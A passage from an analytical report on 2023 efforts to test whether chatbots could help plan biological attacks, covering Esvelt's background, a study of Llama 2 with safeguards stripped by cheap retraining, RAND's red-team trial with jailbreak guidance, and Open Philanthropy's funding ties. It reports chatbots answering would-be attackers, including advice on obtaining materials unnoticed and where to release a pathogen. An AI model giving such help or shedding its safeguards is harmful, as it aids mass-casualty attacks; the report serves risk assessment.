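Esvelt's earlier work helps explain why he conceived the study. He became known for gene drives, genetic changes that spread through a wild population because offspring inherit them more often than usual. According to MIT's *Emerging Technologies Faculty List* (2026), in 2013 he was the first to recognize that the gene-editing method CRISPR could produce them. He and his colleagues took the unusual step of announcing the idea and calling for safeguards before building a gene drive. He said in an interview in *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic* that he had "a bit of a security mindset."

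By 2023 he ran a laboratory at MIT, had co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent catastrophic pandemics, and had a post at the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The paper recommended screening all such orders and having outside specialists test new models. These recommendations fit the work of his two nonprofits. They could reflect what he had long believed, but the overlap also means he was not a neutral judge of the results.

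The New York Times reported that Esvelt had also consulted for both Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025), he disclosed that he had "previously worked with Anthropic on evaluations through MIT," so that work began before March 2025. Neither source shows whether he had a relationship with either company when he planned the class exercise. Soice and colleagues did not credit any company with a role in it.

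Esvelt also had a connection to Gryphon. The New York Times reported that he prepared the test tubes that a colleague took to a White House meeting in 2023. They were evidently for Casagrande's demonstration that April, close to the time of the exercise. Conversations between the two men may have influenced the MIT and Gryphon findings, so the agreement between those findings is weaker evidence than it would be if the men had been strangers.

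The 2024 syllabus for Esvelt's course has sessions on nuclear weapons, climate and animal welfare, and one on AI alignment by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Esvelt was a biosecurity scientist, but he was already in contact with people who worried about advanced AI for other reasons.

### Llama 2 with its safeguards removed

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as an open-weight model. Anyone could download its weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds, and retrain it on their own computers. Within two days, someone had published a version of the smallest Llama 2 model without its safeguards.

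Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested what this could mean for biological misuse. Esvelt and Soice were co-authors, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The researchers recruited 17 people around Boston, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They chose a virus they thought was unlikely to spread widely today because most people have some immunity.

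The participants questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model. Gopal and colleagues called one "Base," although it was Meta's chat model with its safeguards, not the raw pre-trained model that the term usually means. They made the other, "Spicy," by taking a version that an outside developer had retrained to answer anything and training it further on virology papers.

The organizers told participants to state their supposed bad intentions openly, in order to imitate the use of future models. Users could trick the safeguards of 2023, but even a weak safeguard should catch someone who announces a plan for mass murder. The Base model could therefore stand in for a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the Spicy model for the same model after someone had removed them.

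Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The Base model almost always refused them, while the Spicy model nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found the Spicy model much more useful. No participant obtained enough information to get the virus, although one came very close and may have failed only because the model gave a poor answer at a critical point. Made-up facts and references wasted a lot of everyone's time.

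The researchers had written a private checklist of the information needed for each route. When participants missed an item, the researchers asked the Spicy model for it themselves, and it could supply the item every time. They said the model could guide a user who could recognize and ignore wrong answers along the easiest route in 30 minutes. But they had written the checklist, so they knew what to ask and what a right answer looked like. This makes their test poor evidence of what a novice could get from the model, though it is good evidence of the information the model contained.

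The study did establish that removing safeguards is cheap. Retraining the model to stop refusing cost about $200, by the researchers' estimate, while the computing to train it in the first place cost $3 million to $6 million. The extra training on virology papers cost about $20 and made no appreciable difference. John Burden had worried that people could make GPT-4 more dangerous by retraining it on specialist material. This small attempt suggests that doing so takes more than a few papers.

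Comparing the two versions measures the effect of removing safeguards, not uplift. If one of 17 people with only a search engine had also come very close, the Spicy model would have added nothing by that measure. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which assessed studies of the risks of open models, found that Gopal and colleagues offered no comparison with information already on the internet.

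Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that a chatbot makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. They did not claim that the information was unavailable elsewhere. Their argument is a good reason to expect some uplift, but a comparison group with only the internet would have shown how much. In a 2025 presentation, Esvelt acknowledged that there was no such group and said the aim had been to assess uncensored models. He gave the number of participants as 20 rather than 17.

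The presentation also noted that none of the technically trained participants had asked questions that led to outside help, whereas the students without technical backgrounds in the class exercise had. With so few people, this could be chance, but it makes sense that someone who can do laboratory work would not think of asking others to do it. For the same reason, tests that rely on experts, like those of GPT-4 and Claude, could miss a route.

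### What Meta had tested

More than 350 people had taken part in Meta's own red-teaming, according to *Llama 2* (2023), the company's paper on the model. They included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law, creative writing and other fields, but the paper does not mention any biologists. Meta also ran "specific tests" on whether its models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

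The paper reports that the findings "were marginal and were mitigated." It does not explain who ran the weapons tests, what they asked or which version of the model they used. "Marginal" could mean that the model contained little information about weapons, or that it contained more but rarely included it in its answers.

Meta's published figures for red-teaming in general measured how often testers could provoke a bad answer. For one of the smaller models, the rate fell from 1.8 successful prompts per person per hour to 0.45 as Meta improved the safeguards. That measure is useful for a model that stays under the developer's control, but it gave much less assurance for Llama 2 because users could remove the safeguards. Gopal and colleagues showed that the model would then try to answer almost anything.

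Their results do not contradict Meta's description of the findings as marginal, since no participant reached a workable plan, but they do cast doubt on Meta's use of the word "mitigated." *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that Meta had begun uplift testing for chemical and biological weapons, to assess whether the newer model could meaningfully increase someone's ability to plan an attack.

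## Did other biosecurity organizations test chatbots or only comment on them?

RAND ran a controlled test in 2023 and found no significant difference between attack plans written with a chatbot's help and plans written with the internet alone. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, interviewed experts instead. The other institutes' known work was mostly commentary on the risk or on other people's tests, though some may have run tests they never published.

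### Commentary and consultation

On March 8, 2023, six days before OpenAI released GPT-4, RAND's president commented on who could assess AI. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Jason Matheny (2023) told the Senate's homeland security committee that companies outside the national security system were advancing the technology faster than the government could adapt. He added that the expertise needed to assess it was concentrated in the private sector. His testimony did not report a test, but RAND soon faced the same problem because its own study depended on AI companies for access to models. The study's acknowledgments thank Matheny for stressing the importance of research on AI and biology, so some of the interest came from the top of the institute.

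Jonas Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at Oxford, made a more detailed argument that June in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023), which he revised in December. He distinguished language models from biological design tools, which are AI systems trained on biological data to design proteins or other biological agents. He thought language models would mainly give more people existing capabilities, while design tools would let skilled groups make something worse than nature had produced. Chatbot tests address only the danger from language models.

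Sandbrink also divided tacit knowledge by whether a chatbot might replace it. He expected chatbots to help little with muscle memory, such as the feel of handling laboratory equipment. They could help more with undocumented tweaks to a procedure, which someone can put into words, and with problems that require knowledge from several specialties. Like Gopal and colleagues, he thought more people would attempt laboratory work if it looked easier.

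Sandbrink's paper includes one informal test. He asked ChatGPT about a production problem that may have defeated Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons, and it readily described steps whose importance the cult's chief scientist may not have understood. But Sandbrink already knew what the scientist may have missed, and he did not report trying the same question on a search engine. He acknowledged that nobody knew whether chatbots were better than search engines for this purpose. He also noted that the MIT class exercise had no group using only the internet, and called for studies with one.

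Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute, commented on OpenAI's findings soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023. Heather Frase of Georgetown's CSET, also a security institute in Washington, had tested the model before its release, but she did so for OpenAI, and her known work concerned crime rather than pathogens.

On October 30, 2023, NTI published *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (Carter, Wheeler and colleagues, 2023), which covers what AI could do to engineer living systems, what that meant for biosecurity, and how to govern it. According to the executive summary, NTI drew on interviews for its findings. Interviews can show what specialists worry about and which policies they would support, but not how much a particular chatbot helps someone. Nine days after publication, two of the report's authors discussed what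 Congress could do at an NTI event on Capitol Hill.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took part in another consultation that year. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, co-wrote *Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023), which came from a RAND workshop. The paper recommended that red-teaming include people who understood the risks, the field and the likely adversaries, and advised governments not to build mandatory rules around red-teaming alone. Ella Guest, the second author, also worked on RAND's biological study.

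*AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and RAND, described an evaluation in which people asked GPT-4o for help with standard laboratory tasks. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a government laboratory, ran the evaluation, not the Johns Hopkins center.

### How RAND's test worked

Mouton and colleagues divided 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, into 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams, with three assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, another also had a model called LLM A, and the third had the internet and a model called LLM B. The fictional attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. Each scenario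 specified the attacker's aims, the location, the target population and the available resources.

RAND suggested that every main team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan and did no laboratory work. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan, for a team total of up to 240 hours.

AI companies gave RAND secure access to the models, which the teams used through a custom chat interface. The models still had their safeguards, so RAND gave the teams a short guide to using the models that included advice on jailbreaks. RAND prohibited the teams from using the dark web, printed material and sources in other languages. It did not name the models because it did not want people to judge either one by isolated examples.

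Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans on a scale from 1, for a completely unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. They first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the expert who had given the lowest score explained that score first, then the expert who had given the highest explained theirs. After the discussion, everyone submitted a final score. Two of the eight experts worked for RAND and two for Gryphon. Mouton and colleagues did not say whether the experts knew which teams had used a model.

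RAND combined the biology and operations scores into a "viability" score by multiplying them and taking the square root. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations. Its viability score was therefore 2.37, below the ordinary average of about 2.9. The lower figure makes sense because a well-organized attack still fails if the biology doesn't work.

### What RAND found

The table gives the viability scores of the 12 main teams, followed by the averages for viability and for each of its two parts.

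| | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average viability | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |
| Average for biology | 4.13 | 3.63 | 3.13 |
| Average for operations | 3.06 | 3.94 | 2.81 |

For both models combined, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower for viability than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, so if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant only when the p-value is below 0.05.

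With so few teams, the study could have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could detect a difference of about one point, roughly the distance on their scale between a plan with "multiple flaws" and one with "several modest flaws." This estimate is optimistic, because a measured gap of one point would only just have counted as significant, and if the true gap were one point, the measured gap would have been smaller about half the time.

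A single weak team could also change the result. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and RAND suspected that the team had underperformed. Without that scenario, the internet-only teams' lead over the teams with models grows from 0.22 points to about 0.57.

The absolute scores are more informative than the comparison. None of the plans reached 7, the lowest satisfactory score, including those that capable researchers wrote with a model and up to 240 hours of work. This supports RAND's conclusion that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could help with. However, Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the researchers may not have represented real attackers well, or that the exercise itself may have hindered them.

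They suggested a third reason for the low scores, that biological attacks are hard to plan. A terrorism database covering 50 years lists 209,706 attacks, of which only 36 involved a biological weapon. That fits their suggestion but doesn't prove it, since most terrorists may never have wanted a biological weapon.

The three remaining teams all had a model and worked on scenario 3. Two had relevant operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. They received the lowest and third-lowest viability scores of all 15 teams, 1.25 and 2.12. RAND did not set up a similar team with only the internet, so the study left largely untested whether a model helps novices.

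RAND added the other team after the first ones had trouble getting useful answers. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. But the plan came more from careful reading of academic papers than from the model. The team also finished late, so only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar drop would have put the plan below the best one from the main teams.

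The safeguards affected the main teams too. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more readily, but its users lost time getting around its safeguards and checking its answers. The study therefore measured what people could get from models with safeguards. A commenter on the forum LessWrong noted in *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* that this makes the study less relevant to models that people can download and strip of their safeguards. Gopal and colleagues had shown in October that removing them was cheap.

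RAND's findings were easy to misread because its first report, on October 16, 2023, gave examples of what the models had written but did not yet compare the teams' plans. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, the models had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help someone plan an attack. An engineering publication covered the report under the headline *AIs could help plan biological attacks, research finds* (IET). RAND was more careful in its own newsletter, which noted that the answers might be no more dangerous than information already online.

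RAND erred in the other direction in its January 2024 newsletter, which told readers that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack." Walsh thought a similar statement in the press release might be an overstatement, because the study looked only at planning. Mouton and colleagues had written that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk."

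RAND's result applies to the models of 2023. In 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which two other researchers, Brent and McKelvey, argued that newer models did raise the risk. They warned that safety assessments could create false confidence if they relied on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier or used inadequate tests.

### Why Casagrande described a different result

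Rocco Casagrande gave a more worrying account of the study in his statement to the Senate forum on December 6, 2023, about seven weeks before RAND announced the final results. Casagrande (2023) wrote that groups with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than groups without one, while their scientific plans were "not significantly different." He called the finding preliminary because there were few teams. In the published results, neither difference was significant.

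The result closest to his claim is the operations score for LLM A. Teams with LLM A averaged 0.88 points more than the internet-only teams and did at least as well in every scenario, but the p-value was 0.14. Comparing teams within each scenario, to allow for some scenarios being harder than others, lowers the p-value only to about 0.10. Teams with LLM B scored slightly lower on operations than the internet-only teams. For the two models together, the advantage was 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.41.

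Mouton and colleagues did not mention Casagrande's claim, so any explanation of the discrepancy is a guess. It seems most likely that Casagrande was thinking of LLM A alone, since he wrote of "a frontier LLM" although the study used two, and LLM A's teams did have a noticeable advantage in operations. He may instead have seen the experts' initial scores from before their meeting, which could have shown a larger gap. Or he may have used "significantly" to mean "considerably," though that fits less well with what he wrote about the science.

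The published result is the better guide. RAND compared two models on two measures. If neither model made any difference, at least one of the four comparisons would still favor a model this strongly about a quarter of the time (1 − 0.93⁴ ≈ 0.25, treating the comparisons as independent). The chat logs also contained no conclusive evidence that LLM A supplied the ideas behind its teams' better operational plans. In scenario 3, the LLM A team was so confused about the biology that it focused on operations instead, which may partly explain its high operations score.

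### Why so few institutes ran tests

Access to models was an obstacle only for some kinds of test. Anyone could question a public chatbot, but an institute needed the developer's cooperation to test a leading commercial model without its safeguards. Even RAND, which had help from AI companies, tested models that refused many of its questions. Smaller institutes would probably have had at least as much trouble.

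There is also good evidence that skilled staff were scarce. Matheny had told senators that expertise was concentrated in companies. Casagrande wrote that many researchers in the RAND study were unfamiliar with language models and might have worded their requests badly or failed to use the model when it could have helped. Labenz had seen the same problem among GPT-4's testers.

Fear of spreading dangerous knowledge clearly affected how RAND worked. It kept the research on a protected network and edited the teams' requests in the published conversations to hide how the teams had got the answers. The same fear may have stopped other institutes from testing at all, but this is an inference. Legal risk is an even less certain explanation. An institute that asked a chatbot for help with a weapon might have worried about breaking the developer's terms of use or attracting the police, but Mouton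 and colleagues did not mention either concern.

Money mattered most for tests with a proper baseline. RAND's 45 planners had up to 80 hours each, or 3,600 hours in total. At $100 an hour, the rate most of the GPT-4 testers interviewed by Murgia had earned, that time alone would have cost $360,000. Mouton and colleagues thought they would need ten times as many participants to detect a difference as small as 0.22 points, which would bring the cost to $3.6 million. RAND paid for its study from donations and operating income, but a small nonprofit would probably have needed a grant.

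## Did philanthropic money connect AI laboratories with biosecurity experts?

The foundation Open Philanthropy funded Gryphon, RAND and Kevin Esvelt's laboratory, and Open Philanthropy's leaders had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The foundation could well have helped the companies find biologists. But the Llama 2 study is the only test known to have had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and nobody has shown that the foundation asked for any of the tests.

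### Why one foundation funded both subjects

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025, it announced that its new name was Coefficient Giving and said that its mission remained the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

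Open Philanthropy put biosecurity and AI safety under one heading, "global catastrophic risks." When it explained its grant to OpenAI, the foundation said it was "willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact" (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

For example, suppose a donor has $30 million and a good health charity can save one life for every $5,000. The charity would save 6,000 people. If the same money bought a one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive, it would save 8,000 on average. Longtermists would also count everyone who might have lived later, which makes the second option look far better. The calculation is the same whether a virus or an AI system causes the catastrophe, so someone who accepts it has a reason to fund work on both.

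The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. If the true figure were one in a billion, the average would fall to eight lives.

The two subjects overlap when someone uses AI to cause deliberate harm. The 2017 explanation listed misuse among the dangers of AI and suggested that institutions might have to keep some breakthroughs secure. It did not mention biology, but a foundation with a biosecurity program was well placed to connect the two. One of its grantees later did. In February 2024, Esvelt and colleagues wrote that SecureBio had expanded its technical team to study AI misuse because AI had progressed rapidly over the past year.

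### The grants

The table lists grants from before 2024 to organizations involved in the tests or the debate around them. It is probably incomplete.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Media Lab, for Esvelt | March 2019 | $1,000,000 over two years | Research on global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare |
| Gryphon Scientific | May 2020 | $2,000,000 over three years | Data on laboratory safety |
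| MIT Media Lab, for Esvelt | March 2021 | $1,000,000 over two years | Biosecurity research |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | November 2021 | $451,571 over two years | Collaboration with Esvelt's group |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | March 2022 | $100,000 | Support for Esvelt's group |
| MIT Media Lab, for Esvelt | December 2022 | $2,648,881 over three years | Mainly early detection of biosecurity threats |
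| RAND | April 2023 | $5,500,000 | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10,500,000 | Several initiatives, including policy training and a center for China studies |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | 2023 | Unclear | Its biosecurity program |

The grants for Esvelt's work total about $5.2 million. Open Philanthropy said the first supported a mix of causes, while Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology Media Lab — Kevin Esvelt’s Research (2021)* mentions only biosecurity. The largest grant came three months before GPT-4's release, and Open Philanthropy said it was primarily for early detection. Open Philanthropy gave that grant's date when it announced a further $264,000 for the group.

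Some of the money went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy combined four grants in the first sum and later added the $100,000, which Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Support for Kevin Esvelt’s Research* dates to March 2022. The initiative was therefore supporting a biology laboratory before ChatGPT came out.

Esvelt's nonprofit SecureBio received another $1,420,937 from Open Philanthropy for research on the risks of advanced biotechnology. Good Ventures lists $890,000 for the MIT Media Lab to study, with three other institutions, secure ways of screening DNA orders. Soice and colleagues recommended such screening after the class exercise. Neither grant's stated purpose mentions chatbots.

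The Gryphon grant addressed the lack of good data on laboratory accidents, a problem the firm had met in its gain-of-function study. Open Philanthropy's *Gryphon Scientific — Empirical Biosafety Research* says the aim was to make catastrophic accidents less likely. If the grant's three years began when Open Philanthropy awarded it, they ended around May 2023, so Gryphon would still have been receiving the foundation's support when it began testing AI models in February 2023.

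Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Open Philanthropy's biosecurity lead, investigated the Gryphon grant. He also recommended a separate $14 million gift to RAND. Open Philanthropy said RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had designated that gift for biosecurity. At least one person at the foundation therefore knew both organizations that worked on the RAND test, though the gift to RAND may have come after the test.

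The evidence on the last two institutions is weaker. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* is the source for the Nuclear Threat Initiative grant. Open Philanthropy says the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hosted one of the 15 fellows in the first class of the foundation's Technology Policy Fellowship. The foundation spent $2,869,940 on the 2022 fellowships, which Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* describes as placements in AI or biosecurity policy. Some host organizations also received grants.

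### Ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI over three years and said it expected to gain more from the partnership than from the work the money supported. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, was to join OpenAI's board, oversee safety and governance with another member, and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research, analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

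Open Philanthropy also thought it could improve OpenAI's connections with groups concerned about AI risk, and named Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, another of its grantees. None of this concerned pathogens, but it shows that the foundation planned to make introductions. The grant should have ended around 2020, and the foundation held the board seat for only a few years, so the grant is a weak explanation for OpenAI's decision to recruit biorisk experts in August 2022.

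The personal ties are more relevant to Anthropic. In 2017, Dario Amodei was an OpenAI researcher and a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this when it announced the grant. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Dario became its chief executive. When the company approached Gryphon, he had known Karnofsky, one of the foundation's leaders, for about six years.

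Moskovitz was also an investor in Anthropic while his money was supporting biosecurity groups, but it is not obvious that tests that made the company's product look dangerous would have raised the value of his stake. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that in 2025 he moved the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

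Amodei could have heard of Gryphon from a friend at the foundation, and a grants database would not record such a conversation. He or his staff could also have found the firm through its government work, especially the gain-of-function study.

The OpenAI grant began when OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing the partnership. Knowing who made the first approach therefore doesn't fully explain how the partnership came about. The same may be true of Anthropic's approach to Gryphon.

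### Politico's reporting and the replies

In October 2023, Politico described Open Philanthropy as part of a network pushing Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarized Politico's finding that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also reported that the three senators working most closely with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, on AI legislation each had such a fellow.

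Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the July 2023 hearing at which Amodei gave his forecast about biological attacks, also had a fellow in his office. The fellow had come straight from OpenAI. This is the closest link between the fellowships and the tests, but it doesn't show that the fellow arranged Amodei's appearance or influenced what Amodei or Blumenthal said about biology.

Critics worried that the focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict technology companies sooner. Many of Politico's sources also saw a conflict of interest, though a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for staff in government. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight objected to fellows working on policies in which their funder had an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured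 influence*.

A second Politico report, in December, said that RAND had been critical in drafting President Biden's order on AI, including its reporting requirements for developers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The order also called for guardrails against using AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Matheny had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a forthcoming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner.

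Those involved defended the arrangements. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the Horizon Institute, which ran the fellowship, was a separate body. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, he told Politico that Open Philanthropy "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows." RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said RAND existed to research important topics and share the results. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, later told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior staff. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the 1970 law to hire AI experts.

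Levine addressed who chose the fellows, but a funder can influence policy without choosing them. Open Philanthropy brought AI and biosecurity more attention than they would otherwise have had by paying for people to work on them rather than on, for example, hospital costs. Whether that was harmful depends largely on how serious the risks are, and the source of the money doesn't show how serious they are.

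The reporting is good evidence that people with Open Philanthropy's support worked close to those writing AI policy. It is weaker evidence of a push to focus on biological risk, because the criticism mainly concerned long-term risks in general. It also provides little evidence about who started the tests, because OpenAI began recruiting its experts more than a year before the first Politico article, and Gryphon had by then been working with AI developers for eight months.

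### Whose expertise reached the laboratories

Some biosecurity experts doubted that chatbots would help an attacker much, and their arguments seem to have reached AI researchers less often. A Semafor reporter wrote in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that AI researchers worried about biological weapons "rarely mentioned" those arguments. She had interviewed Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who studies past weapons programs by talking to the scientists who worked in them, and Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. She also quoted Casagrande, whose team's tests had left him concerned.

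This fits the idea that a funded network spread some kinds of expertise more widely than others. Anthropic hired Gryphon, an Open Philanthropy grantee. Esvelt, whose laboratory the foundation supported, consulted for both companies. But the observation is one reporter's impression, not based on a count of who cited whom. It also has exceptions. Sandbrink discussed at length which kinds of tacit knowledge a chatbot might replace, and Soice and colleagues tried to answer the objection that novices lack laboratory skill.

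Anthropic also had a practical reason to hire virologists, since a scholar who interviews former weapons scientists may not be able to check a model's answers about a virus. But that doesn't explain why researchers writing about the risk would leave out the skeptics. Open Philanthropy's support also wasn't limited to people who were alarmed about chatbots, since Montague's own center had hosted one of its fellows.

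### From a grant to a test

A grant to a tester shows that the funder and the tester knew each other, but it is weak evidence that the funder asked for a test, especially if the funder supports much of the field.

The more of the field Open Philanthropy funded, the weaker the evidence Gryphon's grant provides that the foundation recommended it to Anthropic. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of the firms and laboratories Anthropic might have hired had received Open Philanthropy money. The chance of Anthropic picking a grantee would be 70% if it chose without the foundation's help, and might be close to 100% if the foundation recommended someone. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should then raise the probability of a recommendation only from 50% to about 59% on learning that Gryphon was a grantee (1 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 0.59).

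A grant for the test itself would be much better evidence.

| Test | Known source of money | Known grant for the test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022–2023 | OpenAI, which paid outside testers | No |
| Claude, 2023 | Anthropic, which hired Gryphon | No |
| MIT class exercise, 2023 | Unclear, but it needed little money | No |
| Llama 2 without safeguards, 2023 | Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| RAND's trial, 2023 | Donations and RAND's operating income | No |
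| OpenAI's 2024 study | Presumably OpenAI | No |

Even the Llama 2 grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy initiated the study. Esvelt and Soice had already worked on the class exercise, and testing a model without safeguards was a natural next step. They or their colleagues could have proposed the study and asked for money, or the foundation could have suggested it.

RAND's trial is the most likely of the others to have used the foundation's money. RAND said that donations helped pay for it, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes the April 2023 gift as partly for research to help policymakers make decisions about emerging technology and security. A trial of chatbots that summer would fit that purpose well. The October gift described in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* came too late to have prompted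 the trial, since RAND published its preliminary report that month. Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend both gifts, so if the April money helped pay for the trial, RAND chose to use it that way.

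## Where were the US government's biodefense agencies?

In the spring and summer of 2023, federal officials seem to have learned about the biological risks of chatbots largely from companies and outside scientists. On October 30, 2023, more than a year after OpenAI began recruiting its testers, President Biden ordered agencies to study the subject. Most of the agencies' known work on it dates from 2024 or later, though they may have done classified work earlier.

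### Before the executive order

Neither Casagrande nor Anthropic mentioned a federal agency asking for the Claude tests, and RAND paid for its own trial. In July 2023 Anthropic said it was briefing the government on the details of its findings. Amodei told senators that month that all the officials the company had briefed found the results disquieting, according to Fox News.

The intelligence agencies' research office, IARPA, was studying language models by October 2023, when Gryphon's Margaret Rush presented her slides for its BENGAL program. But BENGAL studied whether analysts could safely rely on such models, not whether terrorists could use them. Gryphon's list of clients that month included the US government, but that doesn't show that an agency had bought a test of a chatbot. The Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory ran its evaluation later, on GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024.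 The Departments of Homeland Security and Defense did the work described below after Biden's order.

An agency could have tested chatbots earlier and kept the results secret because publishing them would be dangerous. The Senate AI Working Group wrote that its briefings in the summer of 2023 ended with the first classified briefing for all senators that was only about AI. The government therefore had classified material about AI, but it could have concerned foreign armies or hacking rather than biology.

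Any secret testing for biological misuse was probably small or known to few people. Officials at a White House briefing on the subject in April 2023 were startled by what they heard. Biden's order later told the Energy Department to develop tools for evaluating biological threats from AI, which suggests that the department lacked adequate ones. This evidence is indirect, because people in one office often don't know what another is doing in secret.

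### The black box

The April briefing took place in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, where many White House staff work. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande arriving with a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube. The box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that someone would still have had to assemble into a pathogen.

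Riley Griffin, the Bloomberg reporter who broke the story, heard about the briefing from officials who were there. They told her that Casagrande's team had posed as bioterrorists and asked a chatbot what they would need to know. They said the chatbot had helped choose the ingredients and had given advice on how to obtain materials without attracting attention and where to release a pathogen. Casagrande called the box a stunt, and Griffin said it "struck the imagination of Washington."

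The New York Times gave a different account in April 2026. It credited Kevin Esvelt with questioning the chatbot and filling the tubes, and did not name the person who took the tubes to the meeting.

| | Bloomberg, August 2024 | The New York Times, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the briefing | April 2023 | 2023 |
| Who questioned the chatbot | Casagrande's team | Esvelt |
| Which chatbot | Not clearly stated, but the team had tested Claude | ChatGPT |
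| Who prepared the box | Casagrande | Esvelt |
| Who carried it in | Casagrande | An unnamed colleague of Esvelt |
| Likely source | Officials in the audience | Esvelt |

The accounts agree on the box, the tubes, the unassembled ingredients and the setting, so they almost certainly describe the same event. Casagrande's team had been working with AI developers since February, and Esvelt could have asked ChatGPT for the particular ingredients in the tubes. If Casagrande presented all of this together, his audience may not have noticed who had done which part, which could explain why the accounts differ.

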